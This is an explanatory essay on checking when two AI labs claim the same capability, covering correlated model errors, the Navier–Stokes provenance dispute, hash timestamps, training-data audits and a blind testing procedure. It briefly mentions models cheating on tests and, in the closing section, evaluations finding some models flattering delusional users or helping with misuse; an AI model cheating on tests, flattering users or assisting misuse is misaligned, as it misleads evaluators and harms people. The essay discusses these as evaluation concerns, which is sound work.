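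### How often different models make the same mistake

The one-in-two chance in the example may seem pessimistic, but studies of AI models' errors have found overlaps of about that size.

Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they often chose the same wrong option. This happened 60% of the time on a leaderboard of 71 models, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% of the time on a leaderboard of 349 models, where it would give 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Having the same developer added only 2 to 7 percentage points to a pair's agreement, so a difference in developer is weak evidence that two models' errors are independent.

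Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked newer models from three rival companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) to judge which of two answers was better. On 400 pairs of answers, the models were right about 92% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68).

For judges with the same error rate $p$ and an error correlation of $\rho$, the chance that one is wrong when another is wrong is

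$$p + \rho(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.08$ and $\rho = 0.56$, that is about 60%, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. The formula is the same as the one used for lab B, with $\rho$ replacing the one-in-two chance that A's error carries over.

The correlation also limits what more judges can add. A panel of $n$ judges with correlation $\rho$ provides about as much information as $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent judges. At a correlation of 0.56, three judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to fewer than 1.8. These figures measure statistical information and do not predict how accurate a majority vote would be.

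Judges from different companies shared errors about as often as three Google Gemini models did. Hossain and colleagues did not identify the cause. Mistakes in the benchmark's answer key could explain some of it, since accurate judges would all be marked wrong on the same mislabelled pair. Adjusting for how hard each pair was for weaker models made almost no difference.

Other tasks show the same pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Removing questions that might have leaked left the overlap just as large. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a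 majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%.

Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often all models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers the same 330 mathematics problems. All of the models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), compared with the 2.3% predicted from correlations between pairs. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. But if every model fails some problems for a common reason, adding a tenth lab helps no more than adding a third lab.

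*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), however, found almost no correlation (0.12) between the errors of Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, while weaker models in the study had an average correlation of 0.90 with each other. With 62 tasks, the true correlation between Claude and Gemini could be as high as about 0.36, still well below what Hossain and colleagues found for their judges. The overlap in errors therefore varies a lot between tasks and between pairs of models, so it is better to measure it than to assume a figure.

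*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) estimates how alike two models are without access to their training. Tieman and Markou compressed the answers of 38 models to open-ended prompts, using the fact that two texts take up less space when compressed together if they share a lot of structure. Pairs of models that were less alike also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The link was modest (a rank correlation of −0.22 after allowing for ability and similarity of meaning), but it was in the same direction on all ten.

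All these figures describe answers to test questions. People also review a lab's announcement and may catch a model's mistake, so 0.56 is not the chance that two labs' claims are both wrong. The figures apply most directly where labs use models as reviewers. If GPT-5.6 Sol had checked Anthropic's formal statement of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), that would probably have been better than Claude checking its own work, but not nearly as good as a check by an independent expert.

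### Two teams and one model

In late July 2026, two teams submitted papers on the same problem in quantum cryptography to the preprint server arXiv, about three hours apart. Seyoon Ragavan, a PhD student at MIT, wrote one. Prabhanjan Ananth of UC Santa Barbara and Amit Sahai of UCLA wrote the other. Both teams credited the main ideas to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a version of OpenAI's model that runs several agents in parallel.

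The problem concerns unclonable encryption. Someone steals an encrypted bit, stored in a quantum state, and splits it between two accomplices who can't talk to each other. The key then becomes public, and they win if both accomplices recover the bit. They can always win half the time by agreeing on a guess in advance. The aim is an efficient scheme in which they can do hardly any better.

In the scheme that both teams found, the key assigns each quantum bit (qubit) one of three standard measurements or none, and the recipient multiplies the results to get the message. With $n$ qubits, the thieves win with a probability of at most

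$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2^n}{4^n-1}}$$

For 20 qubits, that is about 50.05%.

Ragavan (2026), in *Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates*, described the rival construction and proof as "essentially identical" to his own, apart from the proof of one lemma, and called the two works concurrent and independent. The people probably did work independently. Hall, in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem*, reported that Ragavan and Sahai had heard the same open question at the Simons Institute in Berkeley that month and pursued it separately.

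They also worked in different ways. Ragavan let the model run for two hours at a time, then checked its progress and redirected it. Its early attempts gave weak bounds, so he pushed it towards a simpler kind of argument, and it found a complete proof in the sixth round. Ananth and Sahai used a harness built at UCLA that helps a model propose and criticise solutions.

The second paper adds little evidence that the theorem is true, because the model could have made the same subtle error in both proofs. The separately proved lemma helps a bit, since the two arguments differ there. The human checking and the Lean proof that Ragavan released are much better evidence, though the Lean proof covers only the scheme's correctness and security, not its efficiency.

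The second paper adds a lot of evidence that the model can do this kind of work. One success might have been mostly due to Ragavan's steering. Two successes, with different people and different harnesses, suggest that most of what they had in common came from the model. But nobody knows how many other people tried the problem with the same model after that talk and failed.

The second claim adds no evidence that two labs have the capability, because both papers are evidence about the same OpenAI model. This is easy to miss because the case involves two teams, three universities and two papers. A joint claim by two companies could have the same weakness if both had relied on a third company's model.

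Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai later merged their papers into *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (2026), which includes both proofs of the lemma. According to the paper, AI came up with the approach and developed the proof, but did not ask the research question. The paper also lists a third project as concurrent and independent, *Pauli Encodings & Unclonable Encryption* (2026), in which Pierre Botteron, Sébastien Designolle and Omar Fawzi studied a general family of schemes that includes this one. Botteron and other colleagues had already published a similar scheme that used a much smaller set of keys.

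The constructions may also be identical because the idea was close to the existing literature, so two capable groups might have found it even with different models. The shared model and the idea's closeness to earlier work probably both contributed, but the papers can't show how much each did.

### Simultaneous discovery without copying

Scientists were making the same discoveries at about the same time long before AI. Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace each arrived at natural selection. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that multiple discoveries like these are the normal pattern. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 of them, of which 179 involved two discoverers and 51 involved three. Merton thought that many apparently single discoveries would have been multiple if rivals hadn't stopped work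 when somebody else published.

His collection isn't a random sample of discoveries, so it can't show how common multiples are. But his explanation, that a discovery becomes likely once the necessary knowledge has accumulated, fits AI labs well, because they read the same papers, buy similar chips and choose from the same lists of famous problems.

Some close finishes should also happen by chance. If two labs each solve a problem at a random moment within the same six months, they finish within a week of each other about 7.5% of the time. Over 20 such problems, one or two near-ties are likely even if the labs have no contact. Announcements cluster even more than discoveries do, because a lab with a finished result has a strong reason to publish on the same day as its rival. So the fact that both ETH disproofs were announced on one day is very weak evidence of copying.

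Shared details are stronger evidence of a common source than shared dates, and shared mistakes are stronger still. A teacher would suspect a common source if two students both wrote 7 × 8 = 54 and misspelled the same word beside it, but not if both wrote 56, since they probably learned their tables. Similarly, two correct proofs may match because the problem has one natural solution, but the same unnecessary step or wrong citation in both is hard to explain without a link. That link could be a textbook that both models trained on, so it would not prove that either lab copied the other.

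## Dating each result and tracing where it came from

Matching results can raise the suspicion that one lab's work depended on another's, but finding out usually requires records of each result's provenance, meaning the data, prompts, people, earlier work and dates behind it. In September 2026, OpenAI and a pair of mathematicians announced closely related results on fluid motion about 12 hours apart, and they have disagreed since then over what OpenAI knew beforehand.

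### What each side proved

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. With the fluid's density set to 1, the main equation is

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f$$

where $u$ is the velocity at each point, $p$ is the pressure, $\nu$ is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and $f$ is an outside force, such as stirring. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. A second equation, $\nabla\cdot u = 0$, means that the fluid can't compress.

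The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth. If it doesn't, the speed somewhere grows without limit in a finite time, which is called a blowup. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that the official problem statement offers four routes to the prize. Routes A and B are proofs that smooth flows last forever. Routes C and D, which OpenAI claims to have completed, are proofs that smooth flows can break down, and they allow an outside force.

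Allowing a force does not make the problem trivial. You could pick any flow that speeds up to infinity and solve the equation for the force $f$ that produces it, but $f$ would normally become infinite too. The hard part is finding a flow whose enormous acceleration, pressure and friction terms cancel so precisely that $f$ stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) uses a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a long, thin strand.

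The two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had proved a blowup, also with a smooth force, for the Euler equations, which leave out the friction term $\nu\,\Delta u$. This doesn't settle the prize question, because the same flow in a fluid with friction would need an extra force of $-\nu\,\Delta u$, which becomes infinite at the blowup.

OpenAI's agents also found an Euler blowup that needs no force at all. That is a stronger theorem than the pair's, since a force of zero is perfectly smooth. In November the pair claimed a Navier–Stokes blowup without a force, so the announcements now look like this:

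| | With a smooth force | With no force |
|---|---|---|
| Euler (no friction) | Buckmaster and Alpöge, 7 September | OpenAI, 8 September |
| Navier–Stokes (friction) | OpenAI, 8 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge, 20 November |

Alpöge was working in a personal capacity, and the pair used OpenAI's Codex and GPT-6 Astra as well as Anthropic's Claude, according to Engadget's *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?*. OpenAI's models therefore contributed to both September results, so it would be a mistake to treat September as a tie between OpenAI and Anthropic.

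### A timeline from two accounts

Each side has published its own version of events. Put together, they give the following dates:

| Date | Event | Evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain their Euler blowup | Buckmaster's word |
| 22 August | Lean accepts their proof | Buckmaster's word |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training the internal model it will use | OpenAI's word |
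| 1 September | OpenAI hears rumours that two Millennium problems have fallen and launches its agents | OpenAI's word for the day; both sides agree that the rumours came first |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumours | Buckmaster's word |
| 5 September | The agents reach a Navier–Stokes proof, about 88 hours after the launch | OpenAI's word |
| 6 September | GPT-6 Astra finishes a Lean version, and OpenAI tells Buckmaster about the proof | OpenAI's word for the Lean version; both sides for the calls |
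| 7 September | The pair publish, just before midnight | Public record |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes | Public record |

Outsiders can't confirm the August dates, but they are easier to believe because OpenAI has acknowledged the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem. A company has little reason to concede that to a rival's employee unless it thinks it has to. OpenAI's admission that a rumour prompted its effort is credible for a similar reason, since it makes the achievement look less independent.

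OpenAI's figures are consistent with each other. If the agents started at 8 p.m. on 1 September, 88 hours takes them to noon on 5 September, and the 17 hours Astra needed for Lean end at 5 a.m. on 6 September. Clubic's *OpenAI accusé d’avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme* puts OpenAI's first meeting with Buckmaster in the early afternoon of 6 September. This is weak support, because invented figures can also add up, but a contradiction would have been a reason to doubt them.

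About 100 agents spent roughly 50 hours on the unforced Euler problem. OpenAI decided to concentrate on Navier–Stokes only after seeing their solution, then moved agents over from other problems and gave them the Euler result. By the same figures, OpenAI changed its plan on 3 September at the earliest, and the concentrated effort lasted at most 38 hours.

Buckmaster wrote to OpenAI on 3 September. His email, as he quotes it, names neither the problem nor the method, but he says Alpöge had also received tips that information about their progress had reached the company. The most important evidence is therefore what OpenAI's staff typed into the system between 3 and 5 September, and outsiders have seen almost none of it.

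### How one result can depend on another

Knowing only that someone has solved a problem is the least informative link between two results. OpenAI admits it had heard that the pair had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. They had not, though OpenAI still believed the rumour when it contacted them on 6 September. The rumour helped set off an effort that cost several million dollars in computing, according to Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. Without the rumour, OpenAI might have started weeks later or worked on something else, so the rumour partly explains why the two dates are so close.

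Knowing the route to a solution is worth much more. Most people who looked for a blowup simulated the fluid on a computer and then proved that the errors were small enough. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa worked without computers, adding up an infinite series of smooth layers of flow and using an outside force to keep the equations satisfied. By 2023 they had a blowup for the Euler equations with a rough force. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) describes how they and a third mathematician, Zheng, then extended the method to a fluid with very weak friction, though the force still wasn't fully smooth.

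The remaining step was to make the force smooth. Buckmaster says that almost nobody else he knew of was trying to reach the prize this way, and that a model wouldn't find this approach in a few days from the problem statement alone. According to Scientific American, he alleges that OpenAI already had a team on the problem and moved that team towards forcing after learning about the pair's work.

OpenAI says it gave all four versions of the problem to separate groups of agents from the start, so the idea of a force came from the official wording. This is plausible because the forced versions have been in the problem statement for decades, and the agents could search a saved copy of the internet that included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. According to *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI's manuscript places its construction in Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's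 line of work.

OpenAI also argues that its proofs "differ significantly" from the pair's, which is a better defence for Euler than for Navier–Stokes. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) reports Bubeck's statement that the model solved Euler by totally different means, but adds that the Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's. Bubeck said, "We did not use their prompt or models or proof." The similarity could easily come from the published papers both sides built on. But a tip as short as "try the forced version" could also have influenced which groups got more agents, and the proof would not show it.

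OpenAI could test Buckmaster's claim about what a model would do unaided by running the version it had on 1 September 100 times on the problem statement, with a copy of the internet from the same day. If 30 of the runs chose the layered construction, what happened in September could be explained without a tip. If none did, the result would be harder to interpret, because the real effort used far more agents and fed their best ideas back to them.

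If OpenAI had read the pair's drafts, that would have been a more direct link. The drafts were on OpenAI's computers because the pair had put them into Codex throughout the project. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents "did not see any of their work through any means" before publication, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. No public evidence contradicts this. Buckmaster says that he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data and isn't accusing anyone.

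Training on customers' data is the hardest link to exclude, because a draft can enter the training data without anyone choosing to look at it. According to Clubic's account of OpenAI's help pages, the company trains on content from individual ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless the user opts out, but excludes business accounts and its API by default. Whether the pair's draft could have been used for training therefore depends largely on their account type and settings, both of which OpenAI can look up. De-identification, which removes names and other personal details, gives little protection here because the mathematics stays in the draft.

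OpenAI's answer on training has changed. Buckmaster says he asked about it on 6 September and got no answer. Two days later the company wrote that an indirect contribution from de-identified usage data was unlikely but that it could not rule one out. By late November, according to Hindustan Times, it said it had looked into the matter itself and that Buckmaster's prompts to Codex "could not have influenced the system in any way", including through training.

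A company could honestly reach that conclusion, for example by finding that the account was excluded from training or that the usage data it trained on ended too early. But OpenAI was investigating itself, and the later statement, as reported, covers only Buckmaster's prompts, while the September statement concerned both men's use of its products.

Axios said the dispute raised the wider question of whether researchers can safely use the labs' tools on unpublished discoveries. In practice, someone with a valuable draft can use the account settings to protect it, provided that the lab follows them.

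### Reviews and rival proofs since September

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute wrote in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem had "apparently been settled", and it called its process for evaluating the work and assigning credit "deliberately unhurried". Its rules require a solution to have been in print in a qualifying publication for at least two years and to have won general acceptance, so it can't consider this one before late 2028. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize. Assigning credit may still be awkward for Clay, since Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official problem statement, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story.

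On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't match the argument in its paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code is an accurate solution and that the mismatch is unlikely to be fatal, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs.

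Two proofs would make the provenance harder to trace, because the models that produced them may have learned from different data. The internal model's agents found the original argument, and Astra wrote the Lean version. Comparing the pair's work only with OpenAI's 166-page manuscript would miss anything Astra contributed, so an investigation of the training data has to cover both models.

Other mathematicians are already building on the result, and their use of it is easier to trace because they cite it. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) lists the exact sections and appendices of OpenAI's manuscript that it draws on. Cao, Chi and Nie (2026), in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, start from OpenAI's solution and show that any smooth force on a resting fluid has another force close to it that causes blowup, under a sufficiently loose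 definition of "close". Like the papers that build on the disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, this work assumes that the original proof is right and doesn't check it.

Buckmaster and Alpöge's November paper is harder to assess. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls the result stronger than OpenAI's, but the paper depends on a file of numerical data that the pair had not released by 22 November, so nobody else could fully check it. The paper also appeared ten weeks after OpenAI's proofs, so the pair could have learned from them. Finding out how much they learned would take the same kind of records that Buckmaster wants from OpenAI.

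### Proving a date with a hash

The August dates wouldn't depend on Buckmaster's word if the pair had used a hash commitment, which takes almost no effort. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, also used to identify models in sealed tests. The standard function SHA-256 turns "hello" into a 64-character string beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown file from its fingerprint.

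On 22 August, the pair could have done this:

1. Save the Lean proof as a file, $m$.
2. Generate a random string of fixed length, $r$, for example 64 characters.
3. Join the two and compute the hash, $c = H(m \,\|\, r)$.
4. Publish $c$ somewhere with a reliable date, and keep $m$ and $r$ secret.
5. On 7 September, publish $m$ and $r$.

Anyone could then repeat step 3 and compare the result with the published $c$. To cheat, the pair would have needed two different files with the same hash, so that they could publish the hash in August and choose the file in September. The best known general method for finding two such files takes about $2^{128}$ attempts, which would take more than 10 billion years on computers that tried $10^{21}$ files a second.

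The random string matters most when the secret is short. Suppose OpenAI had committed on 5 September to a single line saying which of the four versions it had proved. Without the random string, a rival who guessed the wording could hash all four possible lines and see which one matched. Adding 64 random characters to the end of the line would make that guessing infeasible.

A match proves that the file existed by the date of the hash, though it might be much older. It doesn't show who wrote the file, because someone who had stolen a draft could make an equally valid commitment to it. It also doesn't show whether a person or a model found the argument, or whose ideas they used.

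People can also make many commitments and reveal only the convenient ones. This hardly matters for proofs, because nobody finds a correct proof of a hard theorem by making 50 guesses, but it matters a great deal for forecasts. A lab could commit in January to ten different scores for its next model, then reveal only the correct one in June as evidence of how well it understands its own progress. To prevent this, each lab could put all its commitments on one numbered public list and agree to reveal every one within, say, two years.

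Hashes would have helped more in October, when OpenAI and Anthropic both dated their disproofs of the exponential time hypothesis to the 16th, ten days before publishing. If each lab had published a hash of its full proof that day, readers could have ruled out that either copied its proof from the other's published paper. The labs might still have learned something from each other before the 16th.

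Publishing a hash can alert rivals. If a specialist in fluid equations posts 64 meaningless characters, people will guess what they are about, and a rival lab may put its own agents on the problem. To avoid this, the author can send the hash to a timestamping service, which adds the date and time, signs the result with its private key and sends it back. The author can keep this signed statement private until somebody disputes the date. Everyone has to trust the service not to backdate, so a careful author would use two or three unrelated services. Another option is a public blockchain, a shared ledger with so many copies that altering an old entry is extremely difficult.

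### Keeping the prompts

To show how it arrived at a proof, a lab needs more than the date of the finished version. It has to preserve the prompts and the agents' messages, preferably in a form it can't edit once a dispute begins.

OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the Navier–Stokes problem. A lab can timestamp a record of that size using a single hash. It hashes each message, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair until one hash remains, which it timestamps. Changing any word in the record would change the final hash. To prove later that a particular message was in the record, the lab can reveal that message and 22 other hashes, one for each round of pairing, and keep the other messages secret.

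This doesn't stop a lab from leaving messages out in the first place, but an auditor can look for gaps by comparing the log with the computing records. OpenAI reports about 130 billion output tokens for the Navier–Stokes effort, so if the log held only 90 billion, the auditor would ask what the other 40 billion were for.

The September dispute shows why summaries aren't enough. By Buckmaster's account, OpenAI first told him that the model had simply received the problem statement, and he learned only during the calls that a whole team had been trying different things. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts. According to its published account, staff did a lot of steering. They suggested versions of the problem to different groups, reassigned agents, gave them the Euler solution and used Codex to combine the best ideas from several groups into new prompts. An outside idea could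 most easily have entered through these prompts, because each one could hint at which approach looked promising. OpenAI says these prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results, and a timestamped log would let somebody check that.

### Training records and an outside auditor

A lab can keep a similar record of its training data. The record lists every dataset behind each version of a model, with its source, its dates and any earlier datasets it came from, and the lab timestamps it before training begins. In the Navier–Stokes case, the record would have to cover several versions, because the internal model was still in training and OpenAI switched its agents to a newer version during the effort.

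Searching those datasets for the pair's text would be only the start, because usage data can reach a model in altered forms, such as practice problems that another model generated from customers' conversations. A search for a sentence from a draft would then find nothing, even if the idea were there. The list therefore needs to include the earlier datasets, so that an auditor could start from the model and trace each dataset back to see whether any of the data came from Codex sessions, and up to what date. If the usage data ended before the pair began their project, that would settle the question without anyone having to recognise an altered idea.

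An auditor would need different records for each suspected link:

| Suspected link | Records to read | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that a problem had fallen | Staff messages and requests for computing power | Conversations nobody wrote down |
| Knowing the route | Prompts, and changes in how many agents each group had | A spoken tip that influenced those decisions |
| Reading drafts | Logs of who opened the customer's data | Copies that reached staff some other way |
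| Training on customers' data | The list of datasets and their origins | Data whose origin nobody recorded |

Labs won't publish most of this, partly because the records contain other customers' data and partly because they would help competitors. But outsiders can examine confidential material and publish their conclusion. OpenAI did something like this in October for its claimed proof that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while five outside physicists examined it. After 15 days they said they were satisfied, and they published the Lean version, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

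The physicists checked whether the result was correct, mainly by making sure that the Lean code matched the problem, and said they didn't claim to fully understand the long proof. An audit of provenance instead needs somebody who can read access logs and trace datasets, as well as a specialist in the field who would recognise the pair's idea in someone else's notation. OpenAI convened the Yang–Mills committee itself, but in a dispute with a customer, the auditor would be more credible if both sides had agreed on the choice.

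The auditor should also read Buckmaster and Alpöge's own Codex and Claude sessions, which would show when the smooth force first appeared in their work and whether they or a model suggested it. If an OpenAI model suggested the idea to them, the same model family might well have suggested it to OpenAI's staff a few weeks later, without any leak.

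## A procedure for testing a joint claim

On 4 July 2012, two experiments at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, made a joint claim of their own. ATLAS and CMS were both searching for the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists had predicted nearly fifty years earlier. At the same seminar, each announced that it had found a new particle with a mass of about 125 or 126 GeV, a unit physicists use for the masses of particles (CERN, 2012). The physicists had arranged in advance for two experiments to look for the same thing, whereas AI labs announce first and outsiders then look for a way to check.

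### Two detectors and one particle

The Higgs boson breaks up almost immediately, so physicists detect it from what it leaves behind, such as a pair of photons (particles of light). The CMS detector measures the photons' energy with lead tungstate crystals, while the ATLAS detector uses liquid argon. Each team recorded and analysed its own collisions. If a fault in the crystals had produced a false signal at CMS, there would have been no reason to expect one at the same mass at ATLAS.

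The teams still had a lot in common. Both used the same collider and some of the same simulation programs, and *Observation of a new boson at a mass of 125 GeV* (CMS Collaboration, 2012) explains that they developed their statistical method together. The common method made the results easy to compare, but a mistake in it could have misled both teams. Two experiments at the Tevatron, an American collider, had seen a weaker excess in the same mass range, which offered some protection against a fault at CERN.

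Both teams also worked blind. CMS formally fixed its procedures for selecting events before anyone looked at the data where the signal would appear. The ATLAS Collaboration's *Observation of a New Particle* (2012) describes how the team froze two of its analyses before looking at the 2012 data. In a third, the team hid the region where the Higgs would appear until its predictions matched the data elsewhere. Without such rules, a physicist who can see a bump while adjusting the selection may unintentionally favour choices that make it bigger.

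The blinding wasn't perfect, because both teams had already published small excesses at 124 to 126 GeV in their 2011 data, so each knew where the other had seen one.

In the papers that followed the seminar, CMS reported a significance of 5.0 standard deviations (sigma) and ATLAS 5.9. Background collisions alone would produce an excess at least that large about once in 3.5 million tries at 5 sigma, and about once in 590 million at 5.9. CMS measured a mass of 125.3 GeV and ATLAS 126.0. The combined published uncertainties give the difference a standard error of about 0.85 GeV, so a gap of 0.7 GeV is to be expected from two measurements of one particle.

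### What carries over to AI labs

ATLAS and CMS studied the same particle, but two AI labs build different systems, and one can have a capability that the other lacks. The AI counterpart of the two experiments is therefore a pair of evaluators who each test both labs' models. Physicists can also produce new collisions whenever they run the collider, but a test question loses its value once a model has trained on it.

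Fixing the analysis before seeing the data and predicting the result both apply directly to testing AI claims. CMS had calculated that a Higgs boson of this mass should give about 5.8 sigma, so readers could see that the observed 5.0 was a little low but unremarkable. If a lab predicted that its model would score 60% on a sealed test and the model scored 95%, the testers would have a reason to look for a leak.

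Physicists also correct for having looked in many places. An excess at one mass is less surprising if the team would have reported it at any of 50 masses. The same goes for a lab that announces the best of six reasoning levels, so the testers should either choose one level in advance or correct for having tried all six.

### The procedure

For AI, the steps would run in this order:

1. The labs and the testers write down the claim. They state the task, the success rate that counts as having the capability, the margin within which two models count as equal, and the most money and time a model may use per attempt. Each lab predicts its own score.
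2. Each lab fixes one version of its model, with its settings, and publishes a fingerprint of the weights.
3. A body that neither lab pays commissions new tasks, keeps them sealed and draws the test set from them at random.
4. The testers run both models on every task in an agreed harness, then again in the harness each lab prefers, with the same limits.
5. Graders mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The rules, including how to count runs in which a model cheats, date from step 1.
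6. An auditor collects the provenance records and dates each result.
7. The body publishes a separate verdict on each of the four questions: confirmed, refuted or not established.

Step 2 comes before step 3 so that neither model can have trained on the questions. Without an enclave, the testers have to trust each lab's word that the model they ran is the version the lab committed to.

Step 3 is the hardest to arrange. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes outside evaluators facing a "lopsided power dynamic" and possible conflicts of interest with the companies they assess. Current plans don't remove either problem. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Each company will therefore choose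 and presumably pay its own auditor.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a safety standards body without government oversight, expected by early 2027 according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). The body could usefully agree on harnesses and the wording of claims, but it shouldn't draw the test questions. A government institute or a charity with its own money would be a better choice for that.

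### A worked example

Suppose lab B releases a model on 16 March and says it can do "the everyday work of a research mathematician". Lab A says the same about its own model on 18 March. Everything in this example is invented except the cost limit.

The testers persuade both labs to accept a narrower claim. They will give each model the exact Lean statement of a lemma (a small result used as one step of a larger proof) from a mathematician's unpublished work. A model has the capability if it produces a proof that Lean accepts, in a single attempt and without human help, at least half the time. Two models count as equal if their success rates are within 10 percentage points.

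Each attempt is limited to $300 and 72 hours, as in Epoch AI's 2026 benchmark of Erdős problems. GPT-6 Astra's run on that benchmark cost nearly $300 per problem, so a model can easily use the whole budget on hard problems.

Mathematicians write 300 lemmas, and a second mathematician checks that each Lean statement is neither false nor trivial. A random draw assigns 20 lemmas to a rehearsal, in which the labs can object to the harness, and 200 to the test. The other 80 stay sealed. The test needs 200 lemmas × 2 models × 2 harnesses, or 800 runs, which cost up to $240,000. The rehearsal adds 80 runs and $24,000. The lemmas cost $1,000 each, and the testers and the auditor cost $140,000. The total is about $700,000, compared with the several million dollars that OpenAI spent on its Navier–Stokes effort.

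| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | The labs and testers agree on the claim, limits and scoring rules, and the labs fix their models |
| 6–35 | Mathematicians write and check the lemmas, and the auditor starts on the records |
| 36–40 | Rehearsal and changes to the harness |
| 41–52 | The 800 runs, 200 at a time |
| 53–60 | Scoring, audit report and verdicts |

These are the results:

| Harness | Lab A solved | Lab B solved | Lemmas only one model solved | A's lead in points (90% interval) |
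|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 124 (62%) | 120 (60%) | 44 | −3.5 to +7.5 |
| Each lab's own | 134 (67%) | 142 (71%) | 40 | −9.2 to +1.2 |

Both labs' claims are "confirmed" on the first question, ability. Even in the agreed harness, where both scored lower, the lower bound of the 95% interval for the success rate is 55% for A and 53% for B, above the required 50%.

The second verdict, that the capability is the same, is also "confirmed", because both intervals for lab A's lead lie between −10 and +10. Lab A scored higher in the agreed harness, and lab B scored higher when each lab used its own, so the test gives no good reason to call either model better.

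The auditor cannot confirm that lab B reached the capability independently of lab A. Lab B's list of training data includes 30,000 Lean proofs that a contractor produced with an older public model from lab A. Nobody knows how much these proofs helped. Lab B could find out by retraining its model without them, but that would cost far more than the whole test. The auditor finds no other link between the labs and gives the joint claim a verdict of "not established".

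Lab A sent the fingerprint of its weights to a timestamping service on 2 March, and that fingerprint matches the version that the testers ran. The test shows what those weights can do, so lab A had the capability by 2 March, even if nobody there had measured it yet. Lab B's own logs go back to 24 February, but the earliest evidence from outside the lab is the release on 16 March. The verdict is "confirmed" for A by 2 March and for B by 16 March, but the order is not established.

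A newspaper could fairly report that both labs have the capability. Someone planning defences should count two labs. A forecaster should be more careful, since lab B's success may be weak evidence of how soon a third lab could succeed without access to lab A's models.

### What labs have tried so far

The nearest thing to a joint test took place in June and early July 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. They published the results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half, which mostly tested how models behave, for example whether they help a user plan an attack or flatter a user who has delusions.

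Some of the arrangements would suit a capability test. Each company relaxed some of its safety filters for the other, and they exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4 to score the conversations, which didn't identify the model being judged unless that model gave its own name.

But each company chose its own tests, and Anthropic used its own model as the judge. Anthropic left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because Anthropic's tools didn't work well with its interface. It also couldn't use tests that depend on a model's private reasoning. Because of these gaps, and because Anthropic knew its own models better, Bowman and colleagues chose to report broad impressions over precise comparisons. They found that o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with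 misuse. The praise for o3 is fairly convincing because it came from a competitor.

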